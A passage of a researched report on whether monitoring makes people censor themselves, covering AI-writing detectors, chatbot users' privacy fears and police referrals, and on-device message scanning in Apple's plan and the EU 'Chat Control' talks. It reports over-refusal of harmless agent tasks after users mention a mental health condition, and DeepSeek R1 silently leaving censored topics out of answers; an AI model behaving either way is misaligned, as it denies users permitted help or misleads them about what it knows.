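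These are individual stories, and reporters look for striking ones, but surveys show that the worry is common. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which three-quarters of British students who use AI felt stressed that a detector would wrongly flag their work. Canadian University Dubai's *Scared of tech?* (2026), citing the same research, gives a figure of 81% for students in the United Arab Emirates. Studiosity, a company that sells student support, commissioned the poll. Students who feel this stress may still hand in the same essays they would have written without it.

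The fear of being falsely flagged is more reasonable for some students than for others. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, says it tests to keep false positives under 1% and doesn't report scores below 20%, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*. Independent tests of other detectors have found much higher false positive rates. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) cites research in which detectors flagged over 60% of English-proficiency essays by non-native speakers but fewer than 10% of essays by native speakers. People writing in a second language tend to choose more predictable words, as chatbots do.

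British universities have made the same mistake in disciplinary cases. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* describes four cases of alleged AI misconduct that the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales published in July 2025. Three involved international or second-language students, and the ombudsman upheld three of the four complaints at least in part. Some schools try to limit the damage. Broward County in Florida, a district with more than 230,000 students, uses Turnitin's scores to start conversations and not to set grades, according to Michigan Public (2025). Students who don't trust that promise still have the same reason to avoid being flagged.

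There is little evidence that detectors change the writing itself. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people to write opinion pieces on remote work with a chatbot's help, and warned 12 of them that a detector would scan their text. The warned writers spent longer and exchanged more messages with the chatbot. But the two groups' texts were similar on every feature that Tabach measured, including sentence length, variety of words and overlap with the chatbot's drafts.

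Human judges then compared pairs of texts and picked the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time. One warned writer had ignored the chatbot and written both pieces alone, and without those two pieces the figure drops to 52%. The nearly 2,000 judgments cover only 41 texts, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Tabach also assigned writers by alternation instead of at random. The warning carried no penalty, and a student who might fail a course would probably try harder.

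Any study of student prose also has to account for students using AI more. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarises work by Mak and Walasek on 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025. After ChatGPT appeared, vocabulary and formality changed and the tone became more positive. When GPT rewrote reports from before ChatGPT, the rewrites showed several of the same changes. Much of the shift therefore appears to come from AI use, and any effect of avoiding detectors would have to be found in the changes that AI use doesn't explain.

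Some students respond to AI detection by dropping the course. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, an instructor who enforces his AI policy with the detector Pangram says that an unprecedented number of students dropped his courses in the first week, after he explained the policy. He suspects that they wanted to use AI, and he can't tell whether those who stayed misused it less or hid it better. Any honest students who left because they feared a false flag would be included in the same figures.

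Instructors can avoid judging style by recording how students work. *I never knew what Provena did* (2026) surveyed students in a first programming course that used such a tool. Many called it fair to those who did their own work but doubted that it would stop the most determined cheats. Students with such a record have less need to avoid unusual words, though they must let software watch the whole process, not only the result.

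### The fall of "delve"

Scientific papers are a longer record of people trying not to sound like a chatbot, or perhaps of chatbots changing. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, "delve", "intricate", "realm" and similar words became much more common in papers. In March and April 2024, several researchers named them as signs of AI writing. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, analysed the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between 2018 and 2024, and found that use of the best-known of these words began to fall in April 2024.

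Other researchers had attributed the drop to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the drop came too early for that, and that the words had acquired a bad reputation. They also point out that the use of "significant" kept rising. They had identified it as a word ChatGPT uses unusually often, but in a paper that drew less attention, and the word is too ordinary to make readers suspicious.

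The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI also updated the model behind paid ChatGPT accounts in April 2024 and said its writing would be more direct and less wordy. The update and the embarrassment came within weeks of each other, so monthly counts can't easily separate their effects.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) concludes that some words associated with AI became rarer because newer models stopped producing them, while authors went on using the models. Kosch and colleagues analysed 14,262 papers from CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. "Underscore", also widely known as an AI word, rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Kosch and colleagues argue that authors would have dropped "underscore" too if they had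 been removing suspicious words.

That argument depends on authors knowing every word on the researchers' lists, but "delve" became a joke and "underscore" didn't. CHI papers also can't settle the timing. Authors submit them the September before each conference, so the first ones written after the spring of 2024 came after both the publicity and the new models. One of Kosch and colleagues' findings fits avoidance better than they acknowledge. Of the 11 words whose use had more than doubled by 2024, seven had fallen below their original level by 2026. If the models had merely stopped overusing a word and people had carried on as before, its use should have returned to about that level. However, it could also fall lower if models now avoid the word and write a large share of the text.

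Geng and Trotta showed how easily an author can hide signs of AI use. They asked a version of GPT to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", and it used those words less but didn't drop them completely. An author who adds that instruction hides her use of a tool and can still say everything she wanted to. The harm falls on the scientist who wrote "delve" for years before ChatGPT and now deletes it for fear that a reviewer will think she cheated.

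Researchers could test whether scientists have been avoiding "delve" by finding authors who regularly used it before November 2022 and checking whether they dropped it in 2024 faster than they dropped words nobody had linked to ChatGPT. They could also have each archived version of ChatGPT revise the same old abstracts and count the words it added. If the older and newer versions added "delve" equally often while its use in published abstracts fell sharply, authors must have been taking it out.

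### What a machine adds

People have to guess how any judge will assess them, but they are more confident, often wrongly, when the judge is human. When it is software, they rely on general ideas about machines, much as TikTok users rely on theories about banned words. Tabach contrasts AI detectors with plagiarism checkers. When the University of Botswana warned students that software would compare their essays with existing texts, copying fell from 20.5% to 16.2%, and the students knew exactly what to stop doing. With AI detectors, nobody can tell a student which of her own sentences will sound artificial. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 detectors on academic writing and found that the same edits raised some scores and lowered others, so no one style is safe with all of them.

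Candidates would guess less if employers explained the criteria, and Goergen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the explanation would change their behaviour. European law already requires some explanation of how high-risk systems reach decisions. But candidates who know exactly what the software rewards can perform for it more precisely, so they might keep performing with a more accurate idea of the criteria.

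Software is also more uniform than people, so its mistakes are more likely to fall on the same people each time. Suppose that teachers wrongly suspect 5% of honest essays, and that each teacher's suspicions are unrelated to the others'. Over ten essays, about 40% of honest students will be suspected at least once, but only about one in 16,000 will be suspected five times or more. Now suppose that every teacher uses the same detector, which always flags the same 5% of honest students because of their style. The number of false accusations is the same, but only those students are accused, and they are accused every time. They have a strong reason to write differently, and each new flag makes their denials harder to believe.

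Real detectors are less consistent than this, and two of them can disagree about the same paper, as Krieger found. Uniform judges might also make the people they judge more alike. In the Harvard Business Review article *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), Goergen and his co-researchers warn that candidates present a "potentially more homogeneous version of themselves". The published experiments show that the average candidate presented themselves as more analytical, which doesn't mean that candidates became more similar. Kosch and colleagues found that the vocabulary of CHI papers had grown more varied.

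The clearest difference between machine and human watchers is scale. Grading all the captions in Almog and colleagues' experiment cost $11.67 with ChatGPT, plus a day to write and run the program, and $6,480 with three graduate students. At the lower price, an organisation can assess work that nobody would have paid a person to read. The fair comparison is therefore often between software and no watcher at all.

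Goergen and colleagues' simulated hiring study included a group whom nobody assessed. These people rated their approach 5.42 out of 7 for being analytical, compared with 5.60 for people assessed by a human and 5.85 for people assessed by an AI. Being assessed at all accounts for 0.18 points of the gap between no assessor and an AI, and having an AI rather than a human assessor accounts for the other 0.25. An organisation that introduces AI assessment where there was no assessment before causes both parts of the change.

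These experiments measured self-descriptions, ideas for a theme park and captions. They did not test whether people are quicker to withhold a political opinion from software than from an official. Karpa's survey in Kazakhstan could be adapted to do so. Researchers would tell respondents that either software or an official would read their answers, and would vary the possible penalty separately. If people care only about the consequences, refusals should rise with the penalty and be equally common for both readers. If about a third of people refused, researchers would need roughly 8,800 respondents per group to detect a difference of two percentage points between the readers.

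*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) concludes that explaining changes in scientific prose will require data on how people write. Explaining how detectors change students' writing will require the same kind of data. A university could choose courses at random to use a detector, tell the students, and compare their saved drafts with those from other courses. Unlike finished essays, drafts would show whether a student replaced "devoid" with "without" after running a check. The researchers would have to persuade students that the drafts would never be used against them, which might be hard with students who already record their screens to defend themselves.

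## Do people hold back from AI assistants?

People who fear monitoring can avoid telling a chatbot about a miscarriage or a debt, whereas students have to hand in their essays even if they distrust the software that checks them. Surveys find that many people expect little privacy from AI assistants but confide in them anyway. In interviews, some users say they avoid particular questions, especially about abortion. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this caution comes from monitoring, or whether it grew after companies began reporting users to the police.

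### Confiding without expecting privacy

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% of them rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered chats more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. They also doubted that their chats would stay private, rating their agreement that they would at an average of 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). Yet 47% had asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, 35% had discussed their finances with it and 27% had used it for mental health support. Because 82% and 47% add up to 129%, at least 29% of respondents must have rated chats as sensitive and also asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice.

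People expect doctors to keep what they tell them secret, but they also confide in chatbots without expecting privacy. Many seem to worry mainly about what people they know would think. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report on an Elon University survey of 1,000 Americans, found that 39% of "AI companion users" had told AI things they would not tell other people. Only 31% had complete trust or a lot of trust that their chats were private. The report defines companion users broadly, including anyone who has used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months. They make up 27% of American adults online, so roughly one online adult in ten has told a chatbot something they would keep from people.

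The written answers support this explanation. One respondent asks AI questions they would ask nobody else, because "actual people would take me seriously and think I'm dangerous". Others would not tell the pollsters what they had told the chatbot, and one objected to writing it down "for somebody to read on a survey", although the company running the chatbot may well have stored the conversation.

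Ignorance may explain some of the rest. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Only 25% of all respondents knew that courts or the police can subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo offers its own private chat service, so it benefits if people worry about its rivals, and it did not weight the results to match the population. The Elon survey had no such conflict of interest and found a similar willingness to confide, which makes the 32% figure easier to believe, but the 25% figure has no such support.

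British users seem to be better informed, or at least more suspicious. For *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. They described ten privacy scenarios, including one in which the authorities used someone's chats as evidence in a criminal investigation. About 93% thought this could happen, and 46% had heard of it before. But a third were not at all concerned about it, while 15% were very concerned.

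Malki and colleagues also asked people what they would be willing to tell a chatbot if the information was relevant to their task.

| Type of information | Not at all willing to share it |
|---|---|
| Banking details | 93% |
| Personal photos | 70% |
| Names and contact details | 66% |
| Documents and other content from work | 48% |
| Personal life and relationships | 33% |
| Health and medical history | 21% |
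| Religion or political affiliation | 17% |
| Sexual orientation | 14% |

People guard details that a thief could use much more closely than details that a hostile government could use. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen) found the same caution about credit card and social security numbers among 267 American users recruited through social media and acquaintances. If most people think of privacy as protection from fraud, monitoring for threats or illegal conduct will not deter many of them. A British user with little reason to fear the police may also be right not to worry about such monitoring.

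In a survey of ordinary users by Malki and colleagues, respondents had taken an average of only 1.4 of the eight precautions listed. About 31% had deleted their chat history, 27% had removed sensitive details from prompts, and 7% had opted out of letting the company train its models on their chats. Removing details before asking is a mild form of self-censorship, but the researchers did not ask whom users were hiding the details from.

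### Questions that people keep back

The clearest evidence that people hold back from AI assistants concerns abortion, which more than a dozen American states have banned since 2022. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 18 people aged 22 to 45 who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion and half in states that allow it. Fifteen were comfortable or neutral about discussing reproductive health in general with a chatbot.

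Many felt differently about abortion. In the states with bans, six of the nine participants said they avoided asking chatbots about it because of the legal risk, and two had asked or said they would. In the other states, five had asked or would ask and four would not. A participant in Tennessee said people in states with bans should assume that such chats go "straight to the authorities". The interviewers chose their 18 participants for variety, so these numbers can't be used to estimate a national rate. But the difference between the two groups is what one would expect if people were responding to the risk of prosecution.

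Participants also held back in smaller ways. One woman wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but decided against it because she did not want to share that. Another asked only general questions about her menstrual cycle and noticed that she got only general answers. A third created a separate account to ask about period cramps, and used a private browser window and a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

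The woman who asked general questions would be easy to miss in a count of chats by subject, because she still appears to be asking about menstruation. But she has left out the facts that would have made the answer useful to her. This resembles algospeak, though a TikTok creator who writes "seggs" loses some of her audience rather than part of an answer.

Vignette studies, which ask people to react to short invented scenarios, have had less dramatic results. Tran and colleagues showed each of 300 respondents 30 scenarios in which someone shared a user's ChatGPT conversations. They randomly varied who received the chats, why, where, which chats were shared, and whether the user had consented. On a 100-point scale, respondents rated the sharing about four points less appropriate when the user had not been told about it than when the user had been asked for consent. Ratings fell less when the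 data still identified the user. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a government agency, or whether the purpose was fighting terrorism or improving the chatbot.

That result is surprising if people mostly fear the state. Respondents rated the average scenario only 38 out of 100 for appropriateness, so perhaps they disliked every version too much for the details to matter much. Rating 30 similar paragraphs is also tedious, and people who rush may notice only the most obvious differences.

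Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support how various privacy controls would change their willingness to talk about anxiety, low mood or relationships. Participants rated the option to delete a conversation or a whole account highest. They rated running the AI on their own device lowest, with odds of a higher rating only a quarter of those for deleting a conversation, even though it could keep the chat away from the company. Some participants didn't understand this option, including one who thought it meant moving a conversation to another device.

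Much of the appeal of deletion came from participants' fears about people they knew. They described a "snoopy spouse", a partner searching a phone, and a relative reading a dead user's chats. Deleting a chat protects against all of these, but it would not undo a flag the company's software had already raised. A few participants worried about the police, and one wrote that being too honest about mental health "could lead to the police showing up at your house".

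Kwesi and colleagues found that the option to keep chats out of AI training made participants feel less protected than any other control did, partly because it alerted them to a use of their words that they had not considered. This fits the first step of Büchi's model, in which a reminder makes people notice monitoring that was already going on. Another 59 participants, about one in six, thought that no control offered real protection. People who have given up on privacy may tell a chatbot as much as people who trust it completely, so their openness is poor evidence that they don't mind being watched.

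### Why these studies cannot isolate monitoring

DuckDuckGo also questioned people who did not use AI, but the other studies recruited only people who had used chatbots. Kwesi and colleagues required monthly use for emotional or social support, and Kaleva and colleagues excluded anyone who had never asked a chatbot about reproductive health. Most of these studies would have left out someone who closed her account after reading about police referrals. They therefore probably understate how many people avoid chatbots, just as interviews with algospeak users miss creators who stopped posting.

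Kaleva's interviewees also gave several reasons for their fears, often in the same interview: advertisers, data brokers, hackers, harassment and prosecutors. A prosecutor with a subpoena needs only a stored chat, so a woman in Texas who asked an assistant about abortion pills would be just as exposed if no software had ever scanned her messages for danger. Nine of the 18 interviewees worried about government surveillance of sensitive chats, and some of them imagined software flagging certain prompts. That is a fear of monitoring, but the interviews cannot show whether those participants would have asked their questions if they had feared only a subpoena.

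The vignettes don't show whether monitoring makes people hold back, because none of them described monitoring. Tran and colleagues varied how chats were shared after someone had written them. Kwesi and colleagues offered people protections, but never told them that software would scan the conversation or that a reviewer might call the police. A useful vignette would describe two versions of the same chatbot, one that stores chats without scanning them and one that scans them for threats, and ask people what they would type into each. Even then, people would be predicting their behaviour while calm, and they might behave differently when upset, such as after a late-night row with a partner.

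### After the disclosure and the arrests

OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer users who threatened others to the police. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai's article on the technology site Futurism, described an angry reaction. But people often keep using products that make them angry. There appears to be no published study of whether people used ChatGPT less or stopped raising certain subjects after the disclosure, nor any similar study of the autumn 2026 arrests that followed reports from Anthropic.

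In two American surveys from 2026, taken nine and ten months after OpenAI's disclosure, about a third of respondents still reported confiding in chatbots. The disclosure did not end the practice, but neither survey had included the same question a year earlier, so confiding could have fallen or kept rising. Both surveys also came before the autumn arrests, which made the risk much more concrete than OpenAI's blog post had.

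The timing of the 2025 disclosure makes its effects hard to study even with good data. In the same month, OpenAI reversed a decision to shut down its GPT-4o model after users protested that they had formed valuable relationships with it, as The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* recounts. These users are the most likely to write about intimate things, and they were upset for a reason unrelated to the police. If intimate chats fell that September, researchers would have to work out which event was responsible. Students also return to their courses in late summer and ask more about essays, which would lower the share of intimate chats in any year.

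Anyone who wants to avoid a referral also has to guess what might cause one. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, read 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. None disclosed which specific facts decide a referral or whether it would tell the user afterwards. Some companies' broad statements about sharing data conflicted with their narrower safety notices, and none explained which took precedence. A cautious person may therefore avoid a whole subject when only a few sentences about it would have put her at risk of a referral.

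### What the assistant leaves out

People can also learn less because the assistant refuses to answer or leaves something out. After a refusal, the user can rephrase the question, look elsewhere or give up. An omission is harder to notice, so the user may have no reason to look further. After a few refusals, people may also stop asking about a subject because they expect to be refused again.

Suppose 1,000 people want to know something sensitive, and 50 of them don't ask an assistant because they fear monitoring. The assistant refuses to answer a tenth of the other 950, or 95 people. If 60% of the people in each group find an answer elsewhere, 20 of those who didn't ask and 38 of those refused go without one. Now suppose the assistant instead gives those 95 people smooth but incomplete answers. If none of them notices, all 95 go without the missing part. In this invented example, hidden omissions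 leave more people without information than refusals or fear do, but a survey about self-censorship would count only the 50 who didn't ask.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for omissions of this kind in R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could compare the reasoning with the answer. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material that Chinese censors have removed, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each.

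Only 12 prompts, or 1.9%, were blocked outright, producing an error message or a blank. In another 72 cases, about 11%, the answer contained none of the topic's key words, although they had appeared in the model's reasoning. Someone who asked about a sensitive court case could receive several fluent paragraphs on something else. Omissions and blocks were most common for topics on the legal system, politics and history, and the researchers found none for technology or the environment.

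The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answer with R1's. The word for "transparency" appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's for 52 of the topics about specific events. R1 also used some words common in the Communist Party's newspaper, such as "innovation", more often than V3 did. The comparison could miss material that both models leave out.

An answer that paraphrased the topic without repeating its key words would count as an omission in this study. None of the 20 harmless comparison topics produced an omission, but if the true rate were 11%, a sample of 20 would still show none about one time in ten. The share of key words that remained in each answer is stronger evidence, and it was significantly lower for the sensitive topics. Unlike readers of a censored newspaper, users who read R1's reasoning as well as its answer could recover some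 of what was missing.

An assistant may also give less help because of what the user has revealed. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave several AI models multi-step tasks, some harmful and others harmless versions of the same kind of work. Some of the tasks came after a short description of the user, a project coordinator who reads, watches films and sometimes travels. A third version added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to the description. The table gives the average score out of 100 for completing harmless tasks, for three of the models whose scores fell most.

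| Model | No description | Job and hobbies | Job, hobbies and mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3 | 55.7 | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5 | 50.7 | 44.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2 | 54.6 | 51.4 |

Mentioning the condition lowered the scores by three to six points, and refusals of harmless tasks (over-refusals) also rose. But the harmless description of a job and hobbies had already lowered the scores by seven to ten points, so prejudice about mental illness cannot explain most of the fall. The effect of mentioning the condition was modest and not always reliable after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. GPT-5 mini scored about 75 in all three versions.

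The same sentence tended to make models complete fewer harmful tasks, so the caution had some benefit. It also gives users a reason to hide things. Someone who wants help with an errand does better on average by leaving out a diagnosis, whether or not anyone is monitoring the chat. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, something a user confided in one could affect how it handles a travel booking months later. A user who discovers this might become more guarded, and a researcher could easily mistake that for fear of surveillance.

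Without any personal description, most models in these tests refused almost none of the harmless tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused 0% and DeepSeek 3.2 refused 0.6%. But the tasks were jobs for an AI agent using software tools, so the results are weak evidence about how models handle questions on overdoses or abortion pills, where a refusal would matter more. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

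Users can keep expecting a chatbot to refuse after it has stopped refusing. Some of Kaleva's participants believed that chatbots would in effect refuse to discuss abortion, even where it is legal, by telling people to see a doctor. One wondered whether ChatGPT was "not allowed to say certain things in different states". A respondent to the Elon survey said they had been tempted to discuss sex with a chatbot but its "guardrails" prevented it. These beliefs are folk theories, like creators' beliefs about banned words on TikTok. Unlike those creators, chatbot users can test their beliefs in a few seconds by asking, though someone who fears that the question itself is dangerous will not do so.

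### Questions that nobody else would hear

A monitored assistant that sometimes refuses may still give people more information than they would otherwise get, because the alternative is often to ask nobody. Fifteen of Kaleva's 18 participants found chatbots useful for reproductive health, and one said she had learned more from a chatbot than from her doctor. Ten valued that chatbots did not seem to judge them. A woman in Ohio, where abortion is legal, asked Google's Gemini how much bleeding should worry her during an abortion at home. If fear had kept her from asking, she might have waited too long to get help.

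People also tell chatbots things that other kinds of monitoring have kept them from saying elsewhere. In written answers collected by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, a respondent with bipolar disorder said they told a chatbot how deep their problems went, including thoughts of suicide, but did not tell their therapist for fear that he would "force me into inpatient therapy". Another respondent described AI as a place to express suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action".

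That trust could disappear if people began to see the chatbot as another therapist with the power to act, even though OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

Some of the gain may not be real, because people who tell a chatbot about a failing marriage might otherwise have told a friend eventually. In the Elon survey, 6% of companion users said their chatbot sometimes discouraged them from talking to other people. Chatbots can also be wrong. One of Kaleva's participants said a chatbot gave her the locations of clinics in Texas that could not legally provide an abortion.

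Even so, AI assistants have probably drawn out far more sensitive questions than monitoring has suppressed. At least a third of people surveyed have told a chatbot something they would keep from others, and someone afraid to ask a chatbot can often use a search engine or a library. But the benefits and losses fall on different people. Someone with an embarrassing rash can get patient help from a chatbot at almost no risk. People whose questions could become evidence, such as a pregnant woman in a state that bans abortion, have the most to lose, and a large average benefit does not compensate them.

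### The records that would show it

AI companies already have much of the data that a before-and-after study would need. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of OpenAI's usage study, reports that 28.8% of non-work uses sought practical guidance and 24.4% sought information. Anthropic has published similar research on Claude. Categories this broad cannot show whether people are avoiding sensitive subjects, since questions about abortion pills and about roasting a chicken could both count as practical guidance. The companies would have to count questions on narrower subjects week by week.

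Non-work messages grew about eightfold over the period of OpenAI's study, so a large group of frightened users could leave without a visible drop in total use. Researchers would need to follow the same accounts from before an arrest to after it, because new users would otherwise hide any change among existing ones.

Researchers should also compare subjects that are equally intimate but carry different risks. If Texans asked less about abortion after a widely reported arrest but no less about menopause, embarrassment could not explain the difference. Comparing them with users in Washington State, where abortion is legal, would show whether the law mattered. After the arrests of Claude users, they could also check whether violent or angry chats declined more on Claude than on ChatGPT. That comparison would understate the effect if ChatGPT users read the same headlines and became careful too.

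Comparing how people respond to two kinds of news would help to separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of storage. A story about a company reporting a user shows that chats are monitored, while a story about a prosecutor obtaining old chats with a warrant shows only that the company keeps them. If sensitive chats fell equally after both, people would be reacting to the existence of a record, and ending the scanning would not bring those chats back. If they fell only after the first, people would be reacting to the scanning.

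Subject counts alone would not show that the woman turned her personal question into a general one. Researchers could use software to estimate the share of health questions that include the user's own symptoms, age or location. If that share dropped while the number of questions held steady, people would still be asking but getting worse answers.

Outsiders would struggle to collect enough data because risky subjects make up a small share of all chats. The Nightly reports that games and role play accounted for 0.4% of the conversations OpenAI studied. If a risky subject were that common, an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth fall in its share would require roughly 370,000 chats before the event and as many after it. A thousand volunteers who each had 20 chats a week would need more than four months to produce the first batch, and they would have to start before anyone knew there would be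 an arrest.

Regulators could ask companies for the counts. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to provide information about companion chatbots. A similar order could require weekly totals by subject, state and degree of personal detail, without requiring companies to hand over any conversations. It could also cover what users do after a chatbot refuses a request. Companies can see whether a person rephrases the question, changes the subject or closes the app, and they could use a short survey to find out whether the person found the answer somewhere else.

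## What happens when scanning reaches phones, schools and workplaces?

Someone who distrusts a chatbot can close it and message a friend. She has fewer options if software scans messages on the phone itself, or if her laptop belongs to her school or employer. Monitoring there also covers words that people never meant to publish. Most evidence of self-censorship comes from web searches, surveys and public posts, so it is a poor guide to how monitoring affects private speech.

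### Apple's plan to check photos on the phone

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. WhatsApp and Signal use it, so neither company can read the encrypted messages. On-device scanning works around this by checking messages or images on the user's phone or computer, before or after they are sent. *When PETs misbehave* (2023), a study of privacy technologies, explains that proposed systems often compare hashes of a user's files with hashes of known illegal material.

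In August 2021 Apple announced a system of this kind for photos that American iPhone users stored in its iCloud service. It would have worked as follows:

1. Apple would put on every phone an unreadable list of hashes of images that child-protection organisations had identified as abuse.
2. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compare its hash with the list and attach an encrypted record of the result.
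3. Apple could open these records only if an account had about 30 matches.
4. An employee would then look at the matching images, close the account if they showed abuse, and report it.

The threshold of 30 matches keeps most accidental errors from getting an account flagged. If the software wrongly matched one photo in a million, someone with 20,000 photos would have a 2% chance of one false match, but practically no chance of 30. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year. This assumes the errors are unrelated and nobody causes them on purpose. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the hashing software from iPhones and made pairs of different images with the same hash.

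Critics worried more about who would control the list. iPhone owners could not check what the list contained, and a government might demand that Apple add pictures of a banned protest symbol. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but it postponed the plan after a month and abandoned it in December 2022. The next year, one of its executives wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

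Apple kept a milder feature called Communication Safety, which checks pictures on a child's phone for nudity and warns the child. It doesn't report anything to Apple, so it gives users much less reason to fear a penalty. Because the 2021 system never ran, nobody knows whether it would have changed which photos people kept.

### Europe's proposal for private messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse material. The draft law, which critics call "Chat Control", included on-device scanning of encrypted messages. The European Parliament rejected that part, and the member states eventually did too, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, netzpolitik.org, 2026). In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages. A critic quoted in *EU Council Approves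 New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) says the text still pressures companies, because it rewards or penalises them according to whether they scan "voluntarily".

Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo already scan some private messages voluntarily, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The temporary law that allows this excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. It lapsed in April 2026, and the EU renewed it in July until 3 April 2028. The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament wants companies to search only the accounts of particular suspects, with a judge's approval, and only for images that have already been identified.

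At least nine member states also want companies to be allowed to scan for new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the privacy community anoni.net, cites a leaked German diplomatic cable for this. Matching software can detect neither, so companies would need a classifier, and most of the people it flagged would be innocent.

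In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture in his account, and the company closed the account and reported him. According to *The New York Times*, the police cleared him, but Google did not give the account back. A parent who has read about him may hesitate to send a doctor such a photo, even though it is lawful.

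As of 2 December 2026, the negotiators had no deal but hoped to finish on 8 December. They had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law. But on 1 December the French news service Contexte published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council. Reuter reports that the proposal would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could make on-device scanning possible. The proposal would lift a prohibition but would not force encrypted apps to scan. If the talks fail, the temporary law stays in force until 2028.

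### Whether any private channel would remain

Opponents of on-device scanning argue that it leaves people with nowhere private to talk. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security researchers described it as bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. Encryption protects a message in transit, but not from software on the device that reads it before it is sent. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU on 1 December to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

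How easily people can avoid scanning depends on where the scanner runs. If WhatsApp scanned messages inside its own app, its users could switch to another app, and so could the abusers. If the phone's operating system scanned everything on the screen, switching apps would not avoid it. Scanning by the operating system would therefore catch more abusers but leave everyone else with less privacy. Apple's plan was closer to scanning inside one app, because it covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud, and anyone could turn that service off.

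Child-protection groups reply that matching known images is a narrow intrusion. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, says the technology is effective, already in use and respectful of privacy. Each new copy of an image is a further violation of the person whose childhood abuse it shows, and that person has a claim to privacy too. Encryption can also reduce the number of abuse reports. Meta began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023. The American clearing house received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and the equivalent of about 29.2 million in 2024, after adjusting for a change in how companies grouped them. It attributed part of the fall to encryption.

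The number of reports is a poor measure of how many children are rescued, since many reports concern the same widely shared images. Some other evidence in the EU talks is weaker. Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 abuse videos found on TikTok, but TikTok is mostly public and already scans uploads, so the example is of little use for judging private chats.

Nobody appears to have measured whether Europeans write differently because companies may scan their messages. The months in 2026 when the law had lapsed are a weak comparison, because people react to the monitoring they hear about and most users probably didn't notice the lapse. Better data may come from 1 February 2027, when companies that scan must publish their hits, error rates and false positives, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish activist blog. Low error rates might calm some people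 who now fear a false accusation, while high ones would show parents and teenagers what they have been risking.

### Assistants that watch the screen or listen

Some newer assistants record far more than a message scanner would, though usually without reporting anyone. Microsoft's Recall, announced for Windows computers in 2024, saves a picture of the screen every few seconds so the user can search for something seen earlier. After security researchers objected, Microsoft delayed it and made it optional. Recall keeps the pictures on the computer, but an abusive husband who knows the password could read his wife's messages in them, even messages she had set to disappear.

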